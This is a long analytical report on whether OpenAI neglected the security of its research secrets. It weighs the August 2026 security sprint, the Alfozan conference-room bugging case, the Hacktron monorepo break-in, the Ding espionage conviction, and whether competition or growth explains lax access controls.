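| November 2026 (reported) | Hired from the CIA | Spies |

Most of the measures OpenAI has publicised target software flaws. They address the kind of problem that the outside researchers in the September article found, though a larger bounty doesn't help a researcher if nobody reads the report. They do little about the problem Reuters's sources described, that too many employees can open research documents. A bounty hunter can't claim a reward for reporting that, and an AI agent looking for vulnerabilities won't necessarily flag it, because the permissions work as OpenAI intended.

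Tenting and the restrictions on sensitive work do address those sources. OpenAI has said less about these measures than about its sprints, perhaps because describing who can see what would help an attacker.

### A working programme or a late one

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". The employees would say the same actions show how much leaders had left undone. Both readings are consistent with OpenAI having made repairs, but they suggest different things about when it made them and what state its systems were in beforehand.

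The timing mostly supports Widmann. The August sprint came before the autumn's embarrassing stories, so it wasn't simply a reaction to bad press about the company's secrets. But it came just after the Hugging Face incident, which may have frightened executives into looking at everything. OpenAI attributes the sprint to its models' new abilities, and these explanations could both be true.

According to OpenAI, teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of the sprint. The company presents this as a sign of speed, but it may also point to neglect. An issue that a team can close in one day was usually not very hard to fix, and OpenAI says that it gathered existing findings into a shared backlog at the start. Someone at the company therefore probably already knew about at least some of the 53. If so, OpenAI could have fixed those earlier with a day's work, but nobody had been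 told to do it until the code red. It is also possible that AI agents found most of the issues in the hours or days before the official start, which would make the number much more impressive.

OpenAI also began the sprint by mapping its systems. At first, people had to know whom to ask to find out which team was responsible for a flaw. An inventory of systems is the first item on the most widely used checklists for corporate security, so it's surprising that a company with this many enemies still had to assemble a usable one in 2026. Many big companies are no better, and OpenAI may have had an older inventory that was good enough for people but not for AI agents. Even so, the need for this work suggests that OpenAI had grown faster than its procedures.

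Other figures make the problem look smaller. Agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and OpenAI could reproduce only 19.5% of findings on running software, so the total number of findings doesn't show how many vulnerabilities there were.

The repairs are also in some doubt. OpenAI admits that follow-up checks found a gap between the fixes engineers had merged into the code and those running on its machines. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a later version of the same account, includes a chart of completed repairs with an added warning that a record of completion does not prove that anyone deployed a fix and independently verified it. The company deserves credit for publishing more than most would. But the warning means that the figure of 53 issues counts closed tickets, and outsiders don't know how many of the holes stayed open for a while after their tickets were closed.

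On balance, the sprint looks like a late effort by an existing programme. Widmann's claim that OpenAI responds decisively is fair for August 2026 and for the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It is much less convincing for the period between the 2023 theft and the first signs of tenting. The board then had two warnings, the theft itself and, by Aschenbrenner's account, a memo about foreign espionage, yet the public record for that period shows a bounty programme and little else. Some work surely went on in private, since Matt Knight's team was there throughout. A gap of about a year might also be reasonable for a company trying to reorganise how hundreds of researchers shared their work.

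Whether OpenAI neglected security depends largely on when it restricted access to the sensitive material that Reuters's sources were complaining about, and OpenAI hasn't given that date. If most of the material was behind strict controls by the end of 2024, the employees were describing a real weakness that the company fixed somewhat slowly. If OpenAI did not restrict access until the summer of 2026, more than three years after a stranger had read its researchers' messages, then "neglected" would be a fair word, and the 3DNews headline would be right on that point.

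## Whether foreign governments could easily obtain OpenAI's secrets

Reuters's sources said outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. To do that, a spy has to get access, find what is valuable, take it out of the company and be able to use it.

Any of these steps can fail, so the whole operation can be much harder than its easiest step. Suppose, for illustration, that a spy has a 90% chance of getting in, an 80% chance of then finding something worth having, a 30% chance of removing it unnoticed and a 50% chance of putting it to use. The chance of succeeding at all four is about 11%. A government that made ten independent attempts at those odds would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, because a company that catches one spy will search harder for the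 next.

A foreign government's odds of success also depend on whether it wants model weights, algorithmic secrets or business plans. Business plans, such as launch dates and deal terms, come up mostly in meetings and the papers prepared for them, and the recording device case is mostly about meetings.

### What prosecutors say about the recording device

Nearly everything the public knows about Abdulrahman Alfozan's conduct comes from prosecutors. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

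The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), released on 13 October, says that Alfozan, the 35-year-old who was arrested, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days.

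Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with government. Executives also briefed government officials and business partners there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several earlier dates.

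Prosecutors describe a good deal of preparation by the former OpenAI engineer accused of spying. The FBI believes he used his wife's chatbot account to plan a recording device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). He allegedly asked, among other things, how to build a "continuous audio recorder", start it when someone spoke, listen live and encrypt the memory card (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

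Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the complaint, reports that the engineer allegedly used an OpenAI productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. According to the court filing cited by AsiaOne, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Of the alleged searches, this one most strongly suggests a foreign interest. But a Saudi engineer thinking of moving home to work in AI might also want to know what his bosses were doing there.

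On 5 October, five days after staff found the recorder, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. ABC News says a hidden camera filmed this, so someone was probably waiting to see who would come back. Bot Mutiny reports that on the same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

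FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with a single offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. It carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

### The alleged Saudi connection

Prosecutors described Alfozan's Saudi ties in a memo filed on 18 October, mainly to persuade a judge that he would flee if released. According to ABC News, they said he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. The royal also asked when he would leave OpenAI, and Alfozan said not until his stock had vested.

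Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. It listed things like finding an apartment, finding his wife a job and getting a Saudi passport for his son. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave.

His wife and infant son left without him soon after the arrest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets. 凤凰网, relaying The Wall Street Journal, adds that, according to prosecutors, the Saudi government had first paid for one-way tickets, and the official booked the two onto a flight to Qatar after the original one was cancelled. It also reports the defence's explanation that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of her visa. If he is her brother-in-law, the tickets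 are much less suspicious.

The royal's messages fit a job offer at least as well as they fit espionage. In those reported so far, the royal never asks Alfozan to record anyone or take anything out of OpenAI. The royal also kept asking when Alfozan would leave, whereas someone running a spy inside OpenAI would usually want him to stay. But hiring is also a way to get algorithmic secrets, because an engineer who moves to a Saudi project takes his experience with him, which is mostly legal.

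### The defence and the state of the case

Alfozan's lawyer first said that he had come to the United States with a dream (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). The legal argument has since focused on whether he would flee and whether the government has any evidence of spying.

The government at first succeeded in keeping Alfozan in custody. On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court and ordered him held without bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his whole bond, which the judge said looked "like a blank check". The concern had a precedent in 2017, when a Saudi student awaiting trial in Oregon over a fatal car crash got out of his ankle monitor and reached home after his consulate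 had helped pay his bail. That student was not a spy, so the consulate's offer to cover Alfozan's bond isn't good evidence that Alfozan was one.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that on 17 November Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027. The judge was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors were objecting to the defence's plan to have Anthropic's Claude review the evidence. Their reasons may be technical, but if the files contain OpenAI's secrets, giving them to a competitor's model would be slightly absurd.

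Tse reversed himself on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, half paid by Alfozan and the rest guaranteed by three old friends. Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. In early December prosecutors asked a judge to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

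Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote in the release motion that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence that his client was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors countered that Rizk was presuming "without support" that their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

Prosecutors also said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes them as saying that dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and that many covered "what may be trade secrets". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that they also allege he uploaded files to Dropbox,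 an online storage service, and photographed confidential files.

If OpenAI has the dates right, the recorder behind the television can't explain a month of recordings, because it was there for only the last days of September. Either there was an earlier listening device, or Alfozan recorded meetings in some other way, perhaps including ones he attended. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, though California's law is stricter. So a large collection of audio could reveal conduct much worse than the current charge describes, or conduct that the charge mostly doesn't cover.

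### No government stands accused

US prosecutors have not charged Saudi Arabia or any Saudi official, or charged Alfozan with espionage. Officials have still talked about the case as if it were a spy case. In the US Department of Justice announcement, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting intellectual property from "foreign threats", but neither official said that Saudi Arabia had ordered anything.

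An economic espionage charge would require proof that he took trade secrets intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The interception charge requires no proof about trade secrets or governments. With a plane leaving on 12 October, prosecutors may have chosen the offence they could prove fastest, and they have said he could face "additional serious charges". They had not brought any by early December, nearly two months after the arrest. This is weak evidence against the spying theory, since forensic work on encrypted devices can easily take longer.

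### Getting access

A government can get past most of a company's defences by recruiting an employee or encouraging someone to apply for a job. Alfozan's alleged conduct suggests that an engineer with ordinary access at OpenAI could look up rooms, calendars and documents about executives' travel. He could not sit in on the executives' meetings, which is presumably why someone hid a recorder where they met. OpenAI's restrictions forced whoever did it to take a much riskier step, which the company detected.

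Outsiders start with less access than insiders, but researchers at Hacktron got into OpenAI's monorepo in less than 72 hours, by a route that became public in September. Plumb reports that they had broken into the community forum on 25 July. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after they reported it. Because the fix was fast and the break-in happened before the August security sprint, it is weak evidence of how hard a similar break-in would be now.

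It is nevertheless the best public evidence for the employees' claim. A small start-up using a commercially available AI model gained access that would probably have let it read most of OpenAI's code, and a large intelligence service has more people, money and patience. The researchers noted that employees connect other services to ChatGPT and Codex, so in theory the accounts could also have led to GitHub, Slack and e-mail.

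The researchers responsibly stopped before reading source code. Their one harmless pull request therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed an unfamiliar session opening thousands of files.

In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had e-mailed malware to its employees, and that its filters had stopped the e-mails sent to work addresses. Companies publicise the attacks they block more readily than the ones they miss, so this report is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed. But it suggests that foreign spies, or people close to them, have already tried to hack the company.

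None of these routes is known to have led to model weights, which OpenAI says are not in the monorepo.

### Finding what is valuable, and how AI agents help

After breaking into a large codebase, an intruder used to have to search for the few parts worth stealing. Most of the files run payment pages, old experiments and internal dashboards. The valuable part might be a few hundred lines that change how a model trains, in a folder whose name makes sense only to the team that chose it. Finding those lines required reading a lot of code, and the longer the intruder stayed in the network, the greater the chance of getting caught.

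Suppose a monorepo has 50 million lines, a made-up figure. A person skimming 1,000 lines a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 100 days to go through it. A hundred AI agents working at the same pace without breaks would need a little over eight hours. In practice they would need less, because an agent doesn't have to read everything. It can search for a term, follow references between files and explain what unfamiliar code does.

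Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, made much the same point to Plumb. Coding agents can search a codebase and understand how its parts fit together, which makes them as useful to someone who takes one over as to the company's own staff. An intruder may not need to bring an agent, because an employee's account can come with one that the company has already connected to its code, as Hacktron's route through Codex illustrates.

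GitHub makes this worse in one respect, because its permissions apply to a whole repository, so an account that can read a monorepo can read every folder in it. Google has finer controls on its own monorepo, but they depend on software it built for itself. A company on GitHub that wants to hide its best work from most of its engineers has to put that work in separate repositories. OpenAI says it does this with much of its best work, so its answer to Reuters addresses the relevant safeguard.

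AI agents probably help hackers and employees from other parts of the company more than researchers on the right team. A disloyal researcher on that team in 2022 already knew where the valuable code was, but the others would have struggled to find it without AI.

Even a very good agent could learn only so much from code. A finished training script shows what a team did, but often not why or which other ideas it tried first. That knowledge is more likely to be in research notes and Slack, which all five of Reuters's sources talked about. Notes are also easier than code for a person or an agent to search, because researchers write them for colleagues to read.

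Agents can also expose the person using them, because a company can log every question an employee puts to an internal tool. Prosecutors have built part of their case on questions that Alfozan allegedly asked. An employee who searched the building on foot would have left much less evidence. But the company's logs won't record a thief's searches once he has copied the repository and can search it at home with his own model.

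### Taking it out, at OpenAI and elsewhere

Code and documents take up little space. At 40 characters a line, those 50 million lines would come to about two gigabytes, which fits on any phone. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its best models, but the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a thousand gigabytes. That still fits on a pocket-sized drive. However, a thief first has to get the data out of a data centre, and a lab that watches outgoing traffic is much more likely to notice a thousand gigabytes than two.

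The best-documented theft of AI secrets happened at Google. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He stole thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, now has Alfozan's case.

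Ding's method was simple. Prosecutors said in the indictment that for about a year he had pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google has one of the best security teams of any company, so if an engineer there could do this for a year, the weakness that OpenAI's employees described is unlikely to be unique to OpenAI.

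The Google engineer's lawyers argued at the start of the trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury disagreed. The argument could be stronger in a case involving a company with looser controls, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a lab lets most of its staff read its research notes, prosecutors might find it harder to convict someone who steals them.

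Nvidia and Palantir have also had disputes over departing employees, neither involving a foreign government. Palantir sued two former employees in October 2025, accusing them of taking confidential material to a rival start-up, which they deny. The French car-parts maker Valeo sued Nvidia in 2023 over an engineer who had left Valeo for Nvidia. During a video call between the two companies, he shared his screen and accidentally showed his former colleagues Valeo's source code. A German court convicted him, while Nvidia denied wanting or using the code. Without that mistake, Valeo might never have found out that he had the code, and a trained spy would presumably have been more careful.

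The claims that material was removed from OpenAI are mostly allegations. If prosecutors are right about the Dropbox uploads, OpenAI's network didn't stop them. Photographs are harder to prevent, since software on a laptop can't detect a phone pointed at the screen. In October, after the arrest but before prosecutors described the audio files, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The statement didn't mention research notes, recordings or business plans.

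### Being able to use it

Stolen weights are the easiest secret to use for anyone with enough chips, and several governments have enough. But a stolen model will soon be outdated, because frontier labs replace their best systems within months, and whoever stole it can't easily improve it without knowing how it was made.

Algorithmic secrets stay useful longer, but using them takes skilled people. A description of a training method is very useful to a lab that is already close to the frontier and has the computing power to try it. It is much less useful to a country without such a lab, at least until that country hires engineers. A list of failed experiments might be the best thing to steal, since it would save a rival from repeating them, and avoiding those mistakes would be unlikely to arouse suspicion.

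A foreign government would need no technical skill to use OpenAI's business plans. A government negotiating with OpenAI over a data centre would benefit from knowing how much the company was willing to pay, but only until the deal was signed.

There is little public evidence about whether stolen secrets get used, even where the theft is certain. Ding's lawyer told the jury that for months his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway, because economic espionage requires a certain intent or knowledge but doesn't require that anyone benefit. His case shows that an insider could take a frontier lab's secrets, but not whether China got anything useful from them.

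### How easy, and for which secrets

The table gives the public evidence about OpenAI alone.

| Step | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets | Business plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Not shown | Shown: the 2023 hacker and outside researchers got into internal systems | Alleged: the recording device |
| Finding what is valuable | Not shown | Shown in part: the 2023 hacker found technical discussions | Alleged: searches for rooms, calendars and executives' travel |
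| Taking it out | Not shown | Shown once, in 2023; alleged again in 2026 | Alleged: recordings on a personal computer |
| Being able to use it | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The employees' claim is fairly well supported for algorithmic secrets. Given the 2023 theft and Hacktron's break-in, a capable intelligence service could very probably have obtained some, especially by recruiting an employee. There is no public evidence that stealing model weights would have been easy, so the claim shouldn't be extended to them.

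The other evidence of espionage is weaker. Alfozan's is the only public court case that links a foreign state to a possible theft at OpenAI, and the government has not charged anyone in it with spying. No one has traced a leak to the practices Reuters described. The 2023 theft comes closest, because tighter compartmentalisation might have left less for the hacker to read on the employees' forum, but OpenAI has never publicly explained how he got in.

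## Whether competition was the cause

OpenAI's leaders decided how well to protect its algorithmic secrets, even if mostly by leaving things as they were. Some of the employees in the Reuters report thought management did this because it was watching Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has made much the same argument under his own name.

DePue resigned in April 2026. In a post on X quoted in AsiaOne's text, he wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The outlets that repeated the quotation didn't report any replies. Reuters didn't date the post or say what prompted it. If DePue wrote it before August, he couldn't have known about the engineers OpenAI moved to security that month. If he wrote it later, he may not have heard about the move or may have thought it too small to matter.

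His wording is also ambiguous. "Can't" suggests that competition gives leaders no choice, in which case a different chief executive would do the same. But he then said that moving fast is more important to them, which sounds like a preference that other managers might not share. Reuters paraphrased his point about competition just before the quotation, so readers can't see exactly how he put it.

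Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Security controls slow research.
2. Rivals are so close that a delay is costly.
3. Leaders therefore accept a higher risk of theft.

Someone could accept the first two and still reject the third, because a lab might lose more of its lead from a theft than from the delay.

### What security costs a lab

Reuters reported or implied several costs of tighter security, which EconoTimes summarises, but there are very few numbers for any of them.

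| Cost | What is public | Measured or asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | A quarter of OpenAI's product engineers joined the August sprint | Partly measured |
| Rewards for outside researchers | Up to $172,000 for one flaw | Measured per flaw, but not in total |
| Friction in daily work | Staff found restricted projects difficult at first | Asserted |
| Harder recruitment | Openness is said to attract researchers | Asserted |
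| Less exchange of ideas | Openness is said to encourage creative work | Asserted |
| Trouble with a listing | Reuters calls it possible | Asserted |

OpenAI can easily afford the maximum bounty that Pogorelec reported. Engineers' time matters more. If the roughly 250 people in the August sprint each gave it two weeks, the sprint took about ten person-years of work. But many were product engineers, whose absence probably delays new ChatGPT features more than it delays research. OpenAI hasn't said whether the sprint delayed any model.

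Compartmentalisation also slows research, which is harder to measure and may well be its largest drawback. If a researcher's training run starts behaving strangely in an open company, she can search Slack and learn within five minutes that another team had the same problem last spring. In a compartmentalised company, she first has to learn that the other project exists, then ask to join it and wait for an answer, or else repeat the other team's experiments. Such delays very plausibly add up across hundreds of researchers. A lab could measure part of this by recording how long people wait for access, but no frontier lab has published such figures.

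The trade-off is much milder for model weights. Most researchers need to run a model but don't need to copy its files, so a lab can restrict copying without stopping them from talking to each other. With algorithmic secrets, colleagues want to share the same knowledge that a spy wants. These are also the secrets the employees were most worried about.

AI agents have worsened the trade-off for code, because splitting up a monorepo now slows a lab's agents as well as its engineers. Plumb's article recommends distinguishing what an agent can read from what it can change or merge. This helps against sabotage, but stealing secrets requires only read access.

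Other controls barely slow anyone down, such as withdrawing an engineer's access to her old project when she changes teams. Finding thousands of these leftover permissions has been difficult, but AI can help. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman describes using models to look for accounts with more privileges than they need, along with other weaknesses. He says models now sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a human sees them. He also had ChatGPT check his personal website, where it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over an hour.

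Brockman was writing about tools that OpenAI sells, and a personal website has no researchers whom security controls could slow down. Still, his argument that AI may change the economics of security in defenders' favour is reasonable for software flaws and stale permissions. It doesn't help much with permissions people still need, because removing those stops them from reading each other's work. Only some security controls slow research, so a leader who rejected all of them because of the race would have been making a mistake even on competitive grounds.

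### How close the rivals are

By 2026, OpenAI's competitors were close enough that losing a month mattered. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would take the company past Anthropic in enterprise adoption. OpenAI was therefore trying to catch up in an important market. Brockman also wrote that companies had released open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with hacking abilities only a few months behind the best.

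It is less clear that OpenAI and Anthropic were such close competitors when the warnings began. Some of the complaints date from before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no mass-market product and Anthropic had no public chatbot. Kevin Roose did report in The New York Times in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had wanted to release ChatGPT quickly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first. But that worry explains a hurried launch in November 2022 better than it explains why nearly everyone could read the code store.

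The year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 is a better test, because the company probably had its most comfortable lead since ChatGPT came out. About a year passed before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. If close competition kept security weak, that year should have been a good time to strengthen it. Yet it overlaps with the period after the messaging breach in which OpenAI's public record shows little besides a bug bounty programme. The company tightened access and ran its sprint later, when competition was closer.

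This is the best evidence against the simple version of DePue's argument, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI's lead may have felt fragile at the time even if it looks comfortable in hindsight, especially with Google reorganising its AI research to catch up. OpenAI may also have done security work in 2023 that it never announced. And competition could have held security back throughout, with other pressures later outweighing its effect.

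### Theft as a way of losing the race

One of those pressures came from competition itself. In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of improperly copying its models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarises a 2025 press report, quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team as saying the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". The person also said the company had been "aggressively" expanding its security staff and practices.

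Someone distilling a model can collect its answers as a customer, without breaking in, so stricter rules on Slack wouldn't have prevented it. But the episode seems to have persuaded OpenAI that a competitor could copy its work, and the company responded by protecting more than its models' answers. Competition can therefore strengthen security or weaken it, depending on whether leaders fear being copied more than being late.

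A lab may have to give up some of its lead to reduce the risk of theft. As an invented example, suppose a lab is 6 months ahead of its nearest rival and has a 50% chance of losing its secrets to that rival. Better security would cut the chance to 20% but delay the lab's progress by 1 month.

| | Without better security | With better security |
|---|---|---|
| Lead if nothing is stolen | 6 months | 5 months |
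| Chance of theft | 50% | 20% |
| Average lead if a theft erases 5 months | 3.5 months | 4.0 months |
| Average lead if a theft erases 3 months | 4.5 months | 4.4 months |

Security reduces the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, so it saves an average of 0.3 months of the lab's lead for every month that a theft would erase. Because security itself takes 1 month off the lead, a lab that cares only about its average lead should adopt it only if a theft would erase more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 months. Leaders who want to win the race could reasonably choose either option, because the decision depends on how much a thief would gain, which is one of the hardest things for them to know.

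The example leaves out a lot. For one thing, a lab's average lead isn't always what matters in a race. If a theft erases 5 months, the unprotected lab ends up 6 months ahead or 1 month ahead, while the protected lab ends up 5 months ahead or level. A lab that only wanted to stay in front would skip the security, because it would be in front whether or not a theft happened. A lab that wanted a lead of at least 3 months would choose the security, since it raises the chance of such a lead from 50% to 80%.

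It also assumes that only one lab loses a month. If the rival had to adopt the same controls and lost a month too, the lab would keep its 6-month lead and be at less risk of theft, so the controls would be worth adopting no matter how much of the lead a theft would erase. The best argument for blaming competition is that each lab may prefer that all of them slow down a little to protect themselves, but none wants to be the only one that does.

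The example also assumes a single theft and a single delay from security controls. Real controls slow work for years, although the delay may shrink as people get used to them, and real spies can return. The example ignores everything a lab protects besides its lead, such as customers' data. It also assumes that the thief is the lab's nearest rival or will pass the secrets to that rival, which is a poor description of most foreign espionage.

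### Harm that falls on the country

If a foreign intelligence service stole a training method from OpenAI and gave it to a laboratory in its own country that sells nothing in the United States, OpenAI would keep its lead over Google and Anthropic. The theft might embarrass the company if it became public, but OpenAI would lose few customers. The United States could lose much more, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing this kind of theft.

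Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the decision. In the invented example, a lab that stood to lose 3 months from a theft would skip the security because adding it would leave the lab a tenth of a month worse off on average. If each theft also did the country harm worth another third of a month, the same security would be worthwhile overall, but the lab would still have no selfish reason to add it.

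Delay also matters less to the country than to OpenAI. If OpenAI slows down by a month and Google overtakes it, OpenAI loses something valuable, but America's lead barely changes. So the government should be more willing than OpenAI to trade OpenAI's speed for security. DePue's remark about national adversaries is most convincing here, because leaders who cared a great deal about beating Anthropic and only somewhat about China would leave the gap he described.

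Even without competitors, an AI company might spend less on security than the country would want. A monopolist would also bear only part of the harm from a theft and would dislike paying for controls that mostly protect others. Showing that OpenAI spent too little by this standard therefore doesn't establish that competition was the reason.

OpenAI also has something to lose from leaks. DeepSeek showed that a foreign lab can become a commercial competitor, and a government frustrated by leaks could impose controls that OpenAI would like much less than its own. Employees and executives also have loyalties that aren't financial. The company's interests probably do differ from the country's, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

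### Stock market listings

Reuters said that added security might complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for enormous initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public. It would most likely do so by slowing growth. Investors would be paying for future revenue, so a company preparing for an IPO has a reason to keep engineers working on products that bring in revenue rather than on security. Axios described a wave of departures among OpenAI's top executives before its expected IPO, including a longtime chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer, and attributed the recent changes to strategy. A management team going through that much change may also have little attention left for controlling who can access the company's code.

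A listing also gives leaders reasons to improve security. A theft shortly before the sale could frighten investors, and shareholders can sue if the company misled them about its risks. Since December 2023, US rules have generally required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If those rules had covered OpenAI in 2023, its executives would have had to consider whether the messaging breach was material, though they might still have decided that it wasn't.

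Enterprise customers also push for better security, because large companies usually check a supplier's security before trusting it with their data. The pressure is limited, though, because these customers mainly care about their own data. A bank wants its documents kept safe, but has little reason to care whether a spy can read about OpenAI's failed training runs.

The timing limits how much the IPO can explain. It might have affected decisions in 2025 or 2026, but employees first raised warnings before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was still far from selling shares to the public. In August 2026, with the IPO already in view, the company assigned a large number of engineers to security. The public evidence doesn't support a much stronger word than Reuters's "possibly".

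### Pressure that every lab shares

Google and Anthropic face the same competition and the same spies as OpenAI. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, thinks foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, though he has an obvious interest in companies believing this. If competition alone determined how well a lab protected itself, labs under similar pressure should be about equally secure. Any large difference between them would have to come from something else, such as their managers, age or size.

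Age and size probably matter a lot. Google had spent years protecting its search engine and e-mail service before the chatbot race began, so it could reuse existing systems, while OpenAI had to build its defences as it grew. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the better comparison because it is also young and grew quickly. However, no public measure tests all three labs the same way. Anthropic may have been more careful than OpenAI, or just luckier, or better at keeping its lapses private.

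### Growth, habit and misjudgement

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build Codex, left OpenAI in 2025 and later described how it worked. According to Dataconomy, he said that the central code repository had become "a bit of a dumping ground", which often led to failures or long processing times, and that senior engineering managers knew about the problems and were working on them. The company also relied heavily on Slack. He compared its spirit to Facebook's early years, when the motto was to move fast and break things, and noted how many people OpenAI had hired from Meta, Facebook's owner.

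The disorder in the repository fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI traded security for speed, because it also slowed engineers down. A company that had carefully weighed theft against delay would have wanted to tidy the repository for both reasons. Habit and rapid growth are better explanations. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in the year he was there. A practice like letting everyone read nearly everything works among a few hundred colleagues who know each other, but it becomes risky in a company of thousands, even if nobody decides to take that risk.

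He also called OpenAI very secretive, saying that Slack workspaces had different permissions and that he couldn't tell outsiders in detail what he was working on. His account suggests that the company didn't care only about speed, and it is fairly consistent with OpenAI's reply that it restricts sensitive work, at least by 2025.

Another possible cause is that OpenAI misjudged the threat. Brockman admitted that, until the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had thought its models less capable of real cyberattacks than they were. He was mainly discussing attacks by AI, and executives would naturally rather admit to an honest mistake than to a bad choice. But leaders who underestimate an attacker will spend too little on security even when they are not rushed. The same applies to the executives who were reassured in 2023 because they thought the hacker was a private individual.

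Competition can work through these other causes. A lab may triple its staff because it fears falling behind, hire people used to moving fast, and put off cleaning its code because a launch is always a few weeks away. People in a hurry are also quicker to believe that a risk is small. In The New York Times's account of the warnings about model testing, executives gave the release schedule as their reason for going ahead, but no comparable statement about protecting secrets from spies is public. The race probably made OpenAI's security worse, mostly through haste and growth, but there is no good evidence that its leaders weighed the risk of espionage and accepted it to win.

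## What security specialists recommend and what it would cost

Searches turned up no comments on the Reuters report itself from named security specialists. They also turned up none from RAND, the American research organisation that has published the most detailed work on protecting AI secrets, or from other policy institutes or established newsletters on security and AI policy.

The most likely reason is that a bigger story displaced it within a week. Most of the specialists whom journalists quoted on AI and espionage that month were reacting to that story.

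### Former agents on espionage in general

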